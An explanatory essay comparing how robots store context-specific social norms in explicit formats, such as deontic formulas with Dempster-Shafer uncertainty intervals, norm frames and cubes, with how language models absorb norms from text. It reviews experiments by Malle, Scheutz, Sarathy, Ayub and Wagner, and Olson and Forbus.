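# Norm competence in robots compared with norms absorbed from text by language models

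## What norms are, and two ways a machine can acquire them

When a phone rings in a library reading room, people expect its owner to silence it or take the call in the lobby. Hardly anyone needs a sign to know this, and often there isn't one. Such expectations are social norms, and a machine that works among people encounters them all day. Engineers have two ways of getting a machine to respect them. They can give a robot an explicit norm system, which stores norms as separate statements that a person can read and edit. Or they can train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on very large amounts of text and rely on it to pick up norms in the process. In this second approach, norm absorption, the model acquires norms without a separate statement of each one. Whatever it has acquired is in its weights, the many numbers that determine its output.

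Suppose the phone belongs to a robot that fetches books for readers. If the robot runs on an explicit norm system, it needs a stored instruction to keep phones silent in libraries. It also needs sensors and software to classify the room as a library, a link from that classification to the instruction, and a planner that turns the instruction into movements (press mute, roll to the lobby, answer). If any of these parts is missing, the robot won't silence the phone, even if the norm is well worded.

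A language model has no such chain of parts. Its training text very likely contained stories, etiquette advice and forum complaints about phones in libraries, so it will probably give a sensible answer if someone asks what to do. Applying the norm when nobody asks is harder. The scene has to reach the model through a description or a camera, the library may be one detail among fifty, and the only request may be to answer the phone. If the model controls the phone, it also has to issue the command to mute it, not just write about muting it.

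### What counts as a norm

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, who runs the Human-Robot Interaction Lab at Tufts University, wrote *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) with Paul Bello. The paper defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, provided that enough people in a community follow the instruction and demand that the others follow it. The share of people who follow a norm is its prevalence, and the strength of the demand is its normative demand. "Doing something" includes mental acts, omissions and bringing about an outcome, so leaving a phone unanswered counts.

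Their coffee examples show how the demand condition separates norms from widespread preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they do not demand it of one another, so it is a preference. Standing in line to order the coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other. The same condition separates norms from personal goals and collective habits.

Values such as fairness, freedom and dignity bear on many actions in many contexts, whereas a norm belongs to a particular context. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), Malle and Scheutz describe the two as levels of one system, with concrete rules such as not eating with one's fingers at the bottom, principles such as politeness to the elderly in the middle, and values such as respect at the top. In *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI*, a 2024 Tufts Now interview, Scheutz says that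 if he opened his umbrella and held it over his head during a meeting, he would violate nobody's values but would clearly be breaking a norm.

Violations of norms often bring sanctions, which are responses, such as rebukes or penalties, that mark an action as a violation. Malle and colleagues deliberately leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm. A community could follow a norm so consistently that nobody ever had to enforce it, and it would still be a norm.

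The definition is loose about how many people are enough. In preliminary research, people stated the norms for various everyday scenes. Agreement on the eight leading norms ranged from 94% for the first to 21% for the eighth. These figures are reported as prevalence rates, but they look like the share of people who mentioned each norm, and someone can obey a norm without thinking to mention it. Prevalence and demand also don't always move together. When a community's norms are changing, people may still strongly demand what fewer and fewer of them do.

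The definition is also hard for a machine to meet. On this account, an agent with a norm representation must know that people follow the instruction and that they demand it of each other. To comply with the norm, the agent must try to follow the instruction for those reasons. A phone with a broken ringer never disturbs a library, but it isn't complying with a norm. Researchers can measure whether a language model behaves as a norm requires. It is much harder to find out whether the model does so because of what a community does and demands, and good behavior alone is not enough to establish that.

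### Norms written into robots

Scheutz told Tufts Now that he came to robot ethics in the mid-2000s and started implementing normative reasoning for robots in 2014. He prefers the term "norm alignment" to the usual "value alignment" for the problem of keeping a machine's behavior consistent with human values. He argues that machines have no values, and that norms are a social mechanism for regulating behavior more than a matter of individual assessment. Because there are too many variables to write down every norm, he proposes that a robot start with the law and some broad principles (don't kill, don't steal, be polite), adapt them to the culture and the circumstances, and learn the local norms where it works.

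Malle and colleagues recommend much the same design, in which a robot starts with a set of legal, moral and social norms and then updates them. It would learn from instruction, from disapproval, and from watching people's actions and their consequences, and it would ask for advice when necessary.

They argue for explicit statements because a machine trained only on rewards and punishments, or on examples of human behavior, cannot express the norms behind what it learns. It can learn to stay quiet in libraries, but it can express only that staying quiet is the best action there. The reason might be a norm, a desire, a habit or convenience, and some common human behavior, such as walking upright, comes from anatomy. The machine also cannot diagnose a conflict between two norms if it has no representation of either.

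That argument only partly applies to language models. A model can state the library norm and discuss at length what to do if the call comes from a hospital. But it is still uncertain whether its statements about a norm describe what drives its behavior.

### Norms picked up from text

Language models first acquired norms as a by-product of learning to predict text, not through research on norms. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) plainly describes the procedure that Anthropic, which develops Claude, and other developers use.

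In pretraining, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a book, news article, piece of code or forum conversation, and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts the model's weights to improve these predictions. Predicting well requires much more than grammar. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a short story that a version of Claude completed after pretraining alone. Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, but doesn't know that he wants the job too. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to represent what both characters want and believe.

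The same reasoning should apply to norms. In most stories where a phone rings in a silent reading room, people turn to look and the owner hurries to switch it off, so a model that predicts this reaction will usually be right. But text also includes many people who break norms, and a model that has only been pretrained can continue a rude character's lines as well as a polite one's.

Post-training narrows this down. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant, and further adjust its weights to bring the assistant's replies closer to what they want. This makes helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. A model's norms therefore come from at least two sources: the writing of a very large number of people and the choices of one company.

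Developers of language models also write norms down. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the values and behavior that the company wants from Claude. Training on it does not give the model an explicit norm system. Anyone can read the document, but editing it does not change a finished model's weights until someone trains the model again. Anthropic did report in 2026 that training on documents about the constitution, or on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, improved alignment, meaning roughly that the model's conduct came closer to what its developers intend. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good outputs.

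Scheutz is wary of relying on language models. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it summarized his work well but credited him with a book he never wrote. He told Tufts Now that the architecture creates patterns that seem likely given the past, so one can never be sure the result is true. One invented book is weak evidence about norms, and models have improved a lot since 2024. But his worry still applies to norms, because what people usually do in libraries may not follow a particular library's rules. Language models could still be useful when, for example, a hospital robot finds the supply closet locked and has to make a new plan, because their training text has a lot about locked doors and how people get them open.

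### Two senses of "norm competence"

Malle and Scheutz use "norm competence" to mean the capacity to represent norms, learn them, activate them in the right situation and apply them. In their 2015 paper, a system of norms is the prerequisite for the broader capacity of moral competence. The other elements of moral competence are a moral vocabulary and the abilities to judge violations, make decisions under norms, and communicate about all of these, for example by justifying an action. They allow that an agent may have some of these elements and lack others.

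Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues use "normative competence" more narrowly. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restates her sense of the term as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to the behavior that produced them, and adjust both how one complies and how one sanctions others.

The same machine can be competent in one of these two senses and not in the other. A language model that follows every familiar library norm but does not understand a librarian's glare has much of the broad capacity and little of the narrow one. The two senses rest on different definitions of a norm. For Li and colleagues, a norm is a community's public verdict on which behavior is allowed and which isn't, and its members enforce that verdict with sanctions that others can see. By Malle's definition, a library where nobody has ever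 had to be shushed still has a norm of quiet, but a newcomer who could learn only from sanctions would have no way to learn it. The broad sense is more useful for comparing robots with language models, since sanctions are only one way either can acquire a norm.

### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

Knowing a norm, noticing that it applies, acting on it, and learning a new one are separate abilities, and a machine can have one without another.

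Knowing is the easiest to test. In a thin sense, a machine knows the library norm if it has stored the norm or can state it on request, which a questionnaire can establish. Noticing, which researchers call activation, occurs when features of a situation bring the relevant norms into use. In people, this can happen without any reminder. Malle and colleagues cite research in which merely seeing a library triggered the "be quiet" norm. A questionnaire cannot test for noticing, because its questions already draw attention to the norm.

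Acting can fail even when the first two succeed. Malle and Scheutz note that young children detect a number of norm violations but often struggle to build norms into their own plans. A machine could fail in the same place, for example by flagging other people's ringing phones without silencing its own.

An agent that follows a stated norm well may still be poor at inferring an unstated one. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without a violation in 90.7% of test episodes when they told it the norm, but in only 44.0% when it had to infer the norm from the behavior and sanctions around it.

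### Standards for comparing the two approaches

Reliability is how consistently a machine follows a norm when it applies, including the hundredth time and when someone words the request differently. Fit to context is how well the machine follows the norms that apply in a situation and no others. For example, the norm of keeping quiet applies in a library's reading room, but not in its café or when there is a fire to report. Auditability is how far an outsider can find out which norms a machine follows, where they came from and how to correct them.

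Askell and Carlsmith weigh clear rules against good judgment as ways of guiding Claude. Rules are more transparent and predictable up front, make violations easier to identify, and make the model harder to manipulate. But they often fail to anticipate a situation, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Judgment can adapt to new situations but is somewhat less predictable and transparent. The constitution generally favors judgment and keeps firm rules for a few cases, such as those where errors would be very serious.

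This suggests, as a fair first guess, that robots with written norms will be reliable and auditable and that language models will be good with context, but it depends on more than the type of machine. A written rule makes a robot's conduct predictable only if one also knows how the robot will classify the room. If it mistakes the reading room for a bookshop, it will break the library norm every time. A readable list of norms is only partly auditable if it doesn't record who taught the robot each one. An outsider can study the developer's document, question a language model and watch its behavior, and still not know which norms the model's weights encode. Askell and Carlsmith themselves warn that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the constitution's ideals.

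## How a robot can store norms and tie them to contexts

A robot can follow a written norm only if someone has put it into a form that a program can search. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) proposed such a form in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* and tested part of it against human judgments. Malle, one of the co-authors, and his collaborators produced much of the later work on the subject.

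### A norm as a formula

The basic form is:

C₁, …, Cₙ ⇒ D(A₁, …, Aₘ)

Each C is a condition on the situation, such as being in a library. Each A is an action or a state, such as yelling or being quiet. D is the norm's deontic type, which is O for obligatory, F for forbidden or P for permitted. If all the conditions hold, D applies to A. A negation sign can go in front of D, so a robot can also store that something is not obligatory.

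One event usually requires several such statements. Sarathy and colleagues describe someone whose phone rings in a library, and who whispers "hold on" and goes outside to take the call. The person is applying a norm to answer calls, a norm against talking on the phone in libraries, and a permission to whisper briefly. A robot without that permission would have to keep the caller waiting in silence until it got outside.

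In the 2019 account by Malle and colleagues, prescriptions create goals in a robot's planner, permissions let the robot continue with goals it already has, and prohibitions stop it from pursuing a goal if any step or result is prohibited.

A robot will rarely be certain that a norm holds. It may have watched only three readers, or asked two librarians who disagreed. Sarathy and colleagues therefore put an uncertainty interval [α, β], a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, in front of the formula. The interval comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which generalizes Bayesian probability. Ordinary probability divides all belief between "the norm holds" and "it doesn't." *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) explains that Dempster-Shafer theory also allows belief in a set of answers, so some belief can stay undecided between the two. The lower number, α, is the share of belief that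 supports the norm. The upper number, β, is 1 minus the share that counts against it. If 0.3 of the belief is for the norm, 0.4 against and 0.3 undecided, the interval is [0.3, 0.6].

The second number is useful because a single probability doesn't show how much evidence there is. A robot that knows nothing about a norm and a robot that has asked a hundred people and found them evenly split would both report 0.5. With intervals, the first would report [0, 1] and the second something close to [0.5, 0.5]. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (2016) describes an earlier robot architecture that already used [0, 1] for maximum uncertainty and [1, 1] for a rule that is logically true.

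Designers can still lose this advantage. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), the humanoid robot Pepper asks a person about its possible actions in each new scene, and starts a new norm at [1, 1] if the answer is yes or [0, 0] if it is no. Later answers adjust the interval, but until then the robot treats one person's answer as certain.

### Reading the library example

Sarathy and colleagues illustrate the format with five norms for anyone who is in a library. The last two columns follow from the intervals.

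| Norm | Content | Interval | Center | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| N2 | Reading is permitted | [0.8, 0.95] | 0.875 | 0.15 |
| N3 | Yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| N4 | Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| N5 | Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The center of each interval shows how strongly the evidence favors the norm, and the width shows how much the evidence leaves undecided. The robot has strong evidence for N1 and N3, none against them, and little left undecided. N2 is almost as well supported, with a little evidence (0.05) that reading is not permitted.

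The list includes N4, the norm that people in libraries must talk, as a candidate that the robot has good reason to reject, with no support and 0.7 against. Rejecting it does not make talking forbidden, because people are free to do many things they have no duty to do. N5 covers whether talking is forbidden. The evidence on N5 is mixed, so a sensible robot would ask someone before relying on it.

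Sarathy and colleagues call N4's interval tight and N5's wider, but both are 0.3 wide. The intervals differ only in their centers, so this pair is a poor illustration of what width means.

N1 and N5 also conflict somewhat, because the robot is almost sure that it must be quiet but quite unsure whether it may talk. The notation doesn't connect the two norms, so a robot would need separate knowledge that talking usually breaks the quiet. Norm frames solve part of this problem. A norm frame is a group of norms with the same context conditions and the same deontic type. N3 and N5 form one, since both are prohibitions for libraries. By learning a whole frame at once, a robot can learn that people who forbid yelling tend to forbid talking too. But this method won't link N1 to N5, because N1 is an obligation and so belongs to a different frame.

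Frames limit the robot's reasoning to one situation at a time, but the computation grows quickly as a frame gains norms. The learning algorithm considers every combination of true and false for the norms in a frame, which makes 64 combinations for six norms and 16,384 for fourteen. Sarathy and colleagues ran it on frames of six. In a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems*, Krishnamoorthy (2019) objected that the algorithm does not scale, and the growth in combinations supports this objection.

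### Adding the strength of the demand

An uncertainty interval doesn't measure how much a community cares about a norm. A robot may be equally sure that people on a train should not talk on the phone and that they should not push another passenger to the ground. If it has to break one of these norms, the intervals give it no reason to break the one about phones rather than the one about pushing.

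Malle and colleagues therefore proposed in 2019 that D should take a value from 0 to 1, called the normative demand, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. They also mention a proposal to represent prevalence as an interval around this value. These numbers mean something different from those in the 2017 library example, where [0, 0.3] for N4 meant that the evidence was against a duty to talk. On the new scale, the same interval for talking would put it on the prohibited side.

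Expressing prevalence as uncertainty is also awkward, because a robot can be quite certain that only half of a community follows a norm. A later version, in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020), avoids this by defining a norm with five elements: the community, the context, the action, the deontic operator with its force, and the prevalence. Force runs from −1 for the strongest prohibitions through 0 for permissions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. The robot can then attach separate uncertainty intervals to its estimates of force and prevalence.

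People appear to think of norms as stronger and weaker. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), Malle ran four online studies of the English words that express these differences. In the last, 190 people ranked and then rated terms on a scale from 1 to 11. Five levels of prescription were clearly separate: suggested (5.4), encouraged (6.3), called for (7.3), expected (8.9) and required (10.3). So were five levels of prohibition, listed here from weakest to strongest: frowned upon, objectionable, unacceptable, barred and forbidden.

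Malle argues that this is more than a fact about vocabulary, because across the studies different words could express the same level. That is a fair point, but participants rated words without any particular action attached. The studies show that English speakers can signal and understand grades of demand, but not that people store a grade with each norm. Malle also leaves open whether the steps between levels are equal, which would matter for a robot that adds up the penalties for violating several norms.

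### Why not a plain if-then rule

In 2019 Malle and colleagues also had doubts about the arrow in the formula. In logic an arrow usually stands for material implication, which is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. So when the robot is not in a library, both "if I am in a library, yelling is forbidden" and "if I am in a library, yelling is obligatory" are true. They cite a 1963 article by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm on duties that arise only when someone has failed in another duty. For example, a reader who wrongly takes a call in the reading room should at least whisper. But as long as nobody takes a call, material implication also makes "if you take a call, you should shout" true.

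Their alternative is D(A, C), in which the operator relates an action directly to a context. A norm then no longer counts as true just because its context is absent. This would make little difference to a robot that only looks up norms for the room it is in, but it matters more for a robot that plans ahead and has to reason about rooms it hasn't entered yet.

They also thought it implausible that C is a long list of conditions that must all hold. A library without readers is still a library. A robot would do better to use the features it can observe to estimate how likely it is to be in one context rather than another.

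Malle, Rosen and colleagues represent this relation as a norm cube, a data structure with contexts along one axis, actions along the second and deontic force along the third. Each filled cell is a norm. A slice through the cube gives all the norms for one context, and the robot treats any action without an entry in that slice as irrelevant. An engineer could print the slice for patient rooms to see what a hospital robot is supposed to do there.

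### What people list, and what they accept

Storing norms by context makes sense only if human norms differ between contexts. Sarathy and colleagues tested whether they do in two experiments with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Both experiments used photographs of eight everyday scenes, including a library, a beach, a boardroom and a jogging path.

In the generation experiment, 100 people looked at four scenes each and had a minute per scene to type what one is allowed to do there. Some were asked instead what one is not allowed to do, or what one is supposed to do. For the library, 84% of those asked about permissions mentioned reading and 68% mentioned studying. Only 32% mentioned being quiet, the best-known library norm, and they tended to mention it late, presumably because few people think of it as something they are allowed to do. Of the seven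 most frequent permissions for each scene, 56 in all, only five appeared in more than one scene.

In the detection experiment, 360 people made yes-or-no judgments. With each picture they saw fourteen actions, seven from that scene's own list and seven imported from other scenes' lists, such as eating (from the beach list) and running (from the jogging path list). People judging permissions accepted 97.2% of a scene's own actions and 66.1% of the imported ones. Acceptance of imported actions varied considerably by scene; it was 43% for the library and 75% for the jogging path.

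Permissions hardly overlap between scenes in the lists, but according to the judgments, two thirds of what people may do in one place they may also do in another. This is probably because people list what a picture brings to mind, and someone looking at a jogging path wouldn't think to mention that washing one's hands is allowed there. If a designer fills a robot's norm base from lists alone, it will lack most of what is permitted.

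Permissions are also the easiest kind of norm to test. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) reported results for all three types, again with eight scenes. In the table, accepting a prohibition means agreeing that the action is forbidden.

| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most frequent norms per scene: share found in one scene only | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
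| Scene's own norms accepted | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| Imported norms accepted | 51% | 65% | 68% |
| Average time to say yes, own norms | 1,087 ms | 1,095 ms | 1,522 ms |
| Average time to say yes, imported norms | 1,330 ms | 1,318 ms | 1,374 ms |

Prescriptions and permissions are tied to contexts much more closely than prohibitions are. Some beaches need a rule about nudity, for example, but murder is prohibited everywhere, so no beach needs its own rule against it. More than half of the prohibitions people listed came up in several scenes, and people took longer to recognize them. Malle and colleagues suggest that people think of a scene's prescriptions as soon as they encounter the scene, but think of a prohibition when they consider the action it forbids.

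If that is right, a robot should probably store the two kinds of norm differently. It could file prescriptions under contexts and prohibitions under actions, checking a prohibition whenever a plan includes its action. Malle, Bello and Scheutz came close to this in 2019. They suggested that planning start from the prescriptions for the context, because comparing every possible step with every prohibition could quickly require too much computation. But starting from prescriptions isn't enough, because a library robot with a good goal, such as fetching a book, could still break a prohibition on the way by driving through the middle of a reading group.

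The 2021 yes-or-no experiment looks like a fuller analysis of the 2017 one rather than independent evidence, since the number of recruits and the wording of the questions are the same. The listing results are better supported. The researchers repeated that task with 120 people per norm type and replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden," in case the negation had slowed people down, and prohibitions still lagged behind. They also asked people what came to mind. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most frequent prescriptions matched those answers, so people in the main task were not just free-associating.

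Another limit is that the experiments used eight very different public places, which will show more contrast than, say, eight restaurants, as Malle and colleagues acknowledge. Dangerous places might also bring more prohibitions to mind. Photographs leave out sounds, such as a ringing phone, and people's reactions, such as a librarian looking up. The experiments also measured what online workers believe the norms to be, not what people do or what they demand of one another, which are the two conditions in Malle's definition of a norm.

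### Recognizing the context first, or reacting to single features

Malle, Bello and Scheutz describe two models of how a robot could get from what its camera records to the right norms. In the first, the robot gathers features until one context is much more likely than the others, and then activates that context's whole set of norms. In the second, each feature activates its own norms, and the robot never identifies what kind of place it is in. A chair activates the norms for chairs, someone else's phone the norms for other people's phones, and a person giving a speech the norms for audiences. The second model relies on such features normally occurring together, so that the norms they activate add up to the right set.

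A robot built on the first model that misclassifies a reading room would lose all the library norms at once. A robot built on the second would keep some of them, but might whisper in a café with bookshelves on the walls. The experiments can't show which model describes people, because a photograph of a library includes the shelves, desks and readers together. A better test would put some of these features in settings where they don't belong.

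The two can also work together. A few norms activated by salient objects could narrow down the context, and the robot could then look for further features that confirm it. In 2019 this was mostly theory. Malle, Bello and Scheutz thought machines could not yet recognize the relations that define many contexts (who is doing what, in which role, where). Models that describe photographs in sentences have since become common, but a model that can describe a scene may not be able to identify which norms apply in it.

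The 2020 design by Malle, Rosen and colleagues begins with the whole context and then refines it. An image classifier picks one of about a dozen broad contexts, such as a hallway or a patient's room, and finer features then select a variant. A nursing robot might start with the norm to be quiet in a patient's room and later learn to answer when the patient asks a question. The robot can store the second norm, which seems to contradict the first, under the narrower context "patient's room and patient asks a question." The team had not yet tested the full model.

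Krishnamoorthy's other complaint about Sarathy and colleagues was that they distinguish norms only by location and ignore, for example, the robot's task. This is true of their examples, but their formula allows any number of conditions. The thesis arranges such conditions in a tree, with the most informative question at the top. In a tree built from people's ratings of household scenarios, that question was whether there was danger. The next question was about the location if there was danger, and about the robot's goal if there was little or none. The intermediate steps of a tree also carry norms, so a robot that is short of time or can't see everything can stop early and still have a norm to follow.

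When the robot meets something new, it substitutes the most similar thing it knows. If it has never seen a guest cooking in the kitchen, it applies the norms for its owner cooking there. Yet Krishnamoorthy also says that the norms for the same task in the same place can change depending on whether the person is a guest, a stranger or the owner. The substitution can therefore go wrong where context matters, though the demonstrations took place in simulated worlds, where such mistakes do little harm. Later work on the problem includes *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023), which proposes behavior trees, a common way to organize a robot's actions, and lists challenges that remain unsolved.

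### Are norms organized as a network?

A list of norms for each context leaves out how norms relate to each other. Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest a norm network in which each node is an instruction with its normative demand, and the link between two nodes represents the probability that the same context activates both. Widely shared or important norms would sit at the core, and weaker ones at the periphery. They expect dense clusters, roughly one per context, with a few norms connecting them. Waiting in line, for instance, might connect the norms for a library's checkout desk to those for a coffee shop. A robot with this network could infer from two or three active norms which others probably apply.

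This hypothesis has little support. In preliminary data, the norms that people listed for a scene clustered together, and widely shared ones tended to come first. The 2021 study measured the second pattern and found a correlation of −0.26 between how early people mentioned a norm and how many people mentioned it. That correlation is weak, and it could arise because people start with whatever is most typical of a place. Malle and colleagues wrote then that they had no direct evidence of how norms are organized. They also pointed out that a norm network can't simply copy the associations between words. Tables and chairs are closely associated, for example, but people should eat at tables and sit on chairs.

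*Beyond the single norm* (2023) provides independent data from three studies with 3,872 participants in total. In the first, 1,000 residents of the northeastern United States estimated how many people in their region held various views on energy and the environment. Views with similar content tended to receive similar estimates. In a later experiment, changing people's estimate for one view also shifted their estimates for connected ones. But these connections come from similar prevalence and content, while the links in Malle's network come from contexts that activate norms together. Many of the items are also opinions that nobody demands of anyone, such as whether offshore wind will create local jobs. The studies did not test whether a scene that activates one norm also activates its neighbors, which is what a robot would need the network for.

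## How people teach norms to a robot with few examples

A robot that starts work in a library has to learn the local norms from the people there, who are busy. On its first day it might get two or three answers from a librarian, a complaint from a reader and a sign by the door. The intervals in the library example were only illustrations, but the same 2017 paper proposed an algorithm for calculating intervals from so little evidence.

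### From answers to intervals

The algorithm of Sarathy and colleagues takes in one data instance at a time. Each instance holds a norm frame (say, six things that people might be permitted to do in a library), a source, the source's endorsement of each norm, and a weight for the source's reliability. The source can be a student, a librarian or a sign. An endorsement is 1 if the source supports the norm, 0 if the source rejects it, and a third value if the robot can't tell. Behavior can count as an endorsement, so a student who is reading endorses the permission to read. The weights matter when sources disagree. In one of the paper's examples, someone is eating in a library where a sign prohibits food, and the robot should presumably trust the sign more.

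Every norm starts at [0, 1]. For each norm N and data instance d, the algorithm first computes how strongly d alone supports N:

Bel(N | d) = Bel(N and d) / [Bel(N and d) + Pl(d and not N)]

Bel (belief) and Pl (plausibility) are the lower and upper ends of an uncertainty interval. The formula for Pl(N | d) is the same with Bel and Pl swapped. If a fully reliable person endorses the norm, d rules out "not N," so both values are 1. If that person rejects the norm, both are 0.

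The algorithm then mixes the result into the old interval:

new Bel(N) = p₁ × old Bel(N) + p₂ × Bel(N | d)

new Pl(N) = p₁ × old Pl(N) + p₂ × Pl(N | d)

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. A large p₁ makes the robot slow to change its estimate, and a large p₂ makes it follow whoever answered last.

Suppose the robot asks three fully reliable people whether whispering is allowed in the library. It gives old evidence a weight of 0.8 and new evidence a weight of 0.2. The first two say yes and the third says no.

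| Answer | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | [0, 1] | 1 |
| Yes | [0.2, 1] | 0.8 |
| Yes | [0.36, 1] | 0.64 |
| No | [0.288, 0.8] | 0.512 |

The last interval comes from 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.288 and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Had the third person said yes, the interval would be [0.488, 1], which is just as wide. Each fully reliable answer multiplies the width by 0.8, whether or not people agree. An engineer can therefore work out from the width how many answers the robot has had, but only the center depends on what those answers were.

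The order of the answers matters too. If the no comes first, the robot ends at [0.36, 0.872] instead. With fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the last five answers carry about two thirds of the total weight, however many came before. If 25 people say yes and the next five say no, the robot ends at roughly [0.326, 0.328]. An interval this narrow leaves almost no uncertainty, yet it is wrong, because 83% of the people said yes.

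A designer can avoid this because the algorithm sets new weights for each answer. If p₂ is 1/2 for the first answer, 1/3 for the second, 1/4 for the third and so on, all answers count equally. However, the robot will then be slow to detect when a norm changes.

### Testing the algorithm on human judgments

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on yes-or-no judgments from their photograph experiment. It processed 30 people's answers about six actions in a library and 30 people's answers about six actions on a jogging path. Four of the actions (running, sitting, walking and washing hands) were the same in both places, so it had to learn that running is fine on the path but not in the library. The intervals narrowed as the algorithm processed more answers, and the estimates converged on the shares of people who had said yes. Repeated passes through the answers in random order gave very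 similar results.

This is a modest success. The shares appear to come from the same answers that the algorithm processed, and a running average approaches the mean of its inputs. The test therefore shows that the procedure keeps the two contexts apart, but not that it can predict how someone outside the original thirty would answer. The researchers also labeled each answer with its context and chose the list of actions, so the system could not have learned a norm about whispering if they had left whispering off the list.

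In a second 2017 paper, *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle made the context less certain. Two simulated agents learned permissions as they moved from a library into a boardroom. One always detected its context correctly, while the other was unsure which room it was in near the threshold, so it counted what it observed there toward both.

The norm for talking shows the difference between the two agents most clearly. In the experiment, 42% of people said that talking was permissible in the library, and all of them said it was permissible in the boardroom. For the library, the agent with reliable detection ended with an interval of [0.27, 0.64]. The unsure agent ended with [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower but doesn't contain 0.42. Sarathy and colleagues had predicted the narrowing, because the unsure agent counts more observations for each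 room. Even so, the result suggests that a narrow interval isn't a reliable sign that a robot has learned a norm correctly.

Their results don't support their further claim that the remaining uncertainty reflects imperfect agreement among people. For the agent with reliable detection, the interval is 0.37 wide both for talking in the library and for reading there, even though everybody accepted reading. The intervals did handle missing data well. This agent had no data on using computers in the boardroom, and its interval for that norm stayed at [0, 1].

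### Pepper's three questions

Ali Ayub and Alan Wagner of Pennsylvania State University tried the format on a physical robot. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, they drove Pepper through ten places on their campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each stop Pepper turned its head for 20 seconds to film the room, guessed what kind of room it was, and asked a person for the right label. It recognized four of the five new kinds as new, and correctly labeled four of the five rooms whose kind it had already seen.

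The robot then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do there, choosing at random from six actions such as talking loudly, watching through its camera and walking around. The questions took about ten seconds in total. Ayub and Wagner chose the limit of three arbitrarily, reasonably assuming that people get annoyed by a robot that keeps asking. The experimenter typed the answers, basing them on results from the earlier norm studies.

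Pepper learned 24 norms. Eighteen had intervals of [0, 0] or [1, 1], and the other six were half undecided. Pepper could ask at most six questions per kind of room, so each of the 18 must rest on a single answer. Whenever it asked about the same action twice, the second answer contradicted the first.

The experimenter said quiet talking was not permissible in the first library but permissible in the second. Pepper's interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. Under the 0.8 and 0.2 weights, it would have gone to [0.2, 0.2]. The conflicting instructions widened Pepper's interval, whereas the interval in the whispering example only narrowed. So [0, 0.5] can mean different things in two robots that use the same notation, and an auditor would need to know how each robot updates its intervals.

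The conflict may also come from combining different contexts rather than from disagreement. If two libraries have different rules, a robot that treats both as the same context, "library", will be unsure about the rules of each, however carefully people answer. A better response would be to split the context, which the scheme of Malle, Rosen and colleagues allows.

### Learning from what people say is required

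People usually teach norms by saying things like "you should," "you don't have to" or "nobody does that here," not by answering questionnaires. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* describes a working system, built by Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus of Northwestern University, that learns from such English sentences. The system parses a sentence and then checks whether the speaker is evaluating a behavior or reporting how common it is. It uses "You should not eat on the bus" to fill in the behavior's deontic type and "People never eat on the bus" to fill in its prevalence. Because it stores the two separately, it can represent cheating as common but not permissible.

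In later theoretical work, Olson and Forbus asked what any method for combining such statements should guarantee. They treat a behavior in a given context as exactly one of obligatory, impermissible or optional. Many statements leave more than one of these possible. If a regular tells the library robot "you don't have to mute your phone in the café," muting isn't obligatory, but it could be either optional or impermissible. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the robot assign belief to the pair as a whole, in an amount that depends on how reliable the speaker is, and leave the rest of its belief uncommitted.

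Suppose two regulars say this, each with a reliability of 0.8. The probability that both are unreliable is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the support for "not obligatory" is 0.96. Then a barista says that the robot must mute its phone, but her manager is standing next to her, so the robot gives her statement a reliability of only 0.4. Dempster's rule of combination multiplies the beliefs from the two sides, discards the part where they contradict each other (0.96 × 0.4 = 0.384), and rescales the rest. The support for "not obligatory" is then 0.576 / 0.616, or about 0.935, the support for "obligatory" is about 0.026, and about 0.039 stays undecided. The interval for "not obligatory" is therefore about [0.935, 0.974].

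The theory has six axioms:

- Agreement between speakers strengthens a conclusion, and disagreement weakens it.
- The order in which the robot combines statements makes no difference.
- Neither does the way it groups them.
- Counting the same statement twice changes nothing.
- No speaker's testimony completely cancels another's.
- The robot never accepts two incompatible statuses for the same behavior in the same context.

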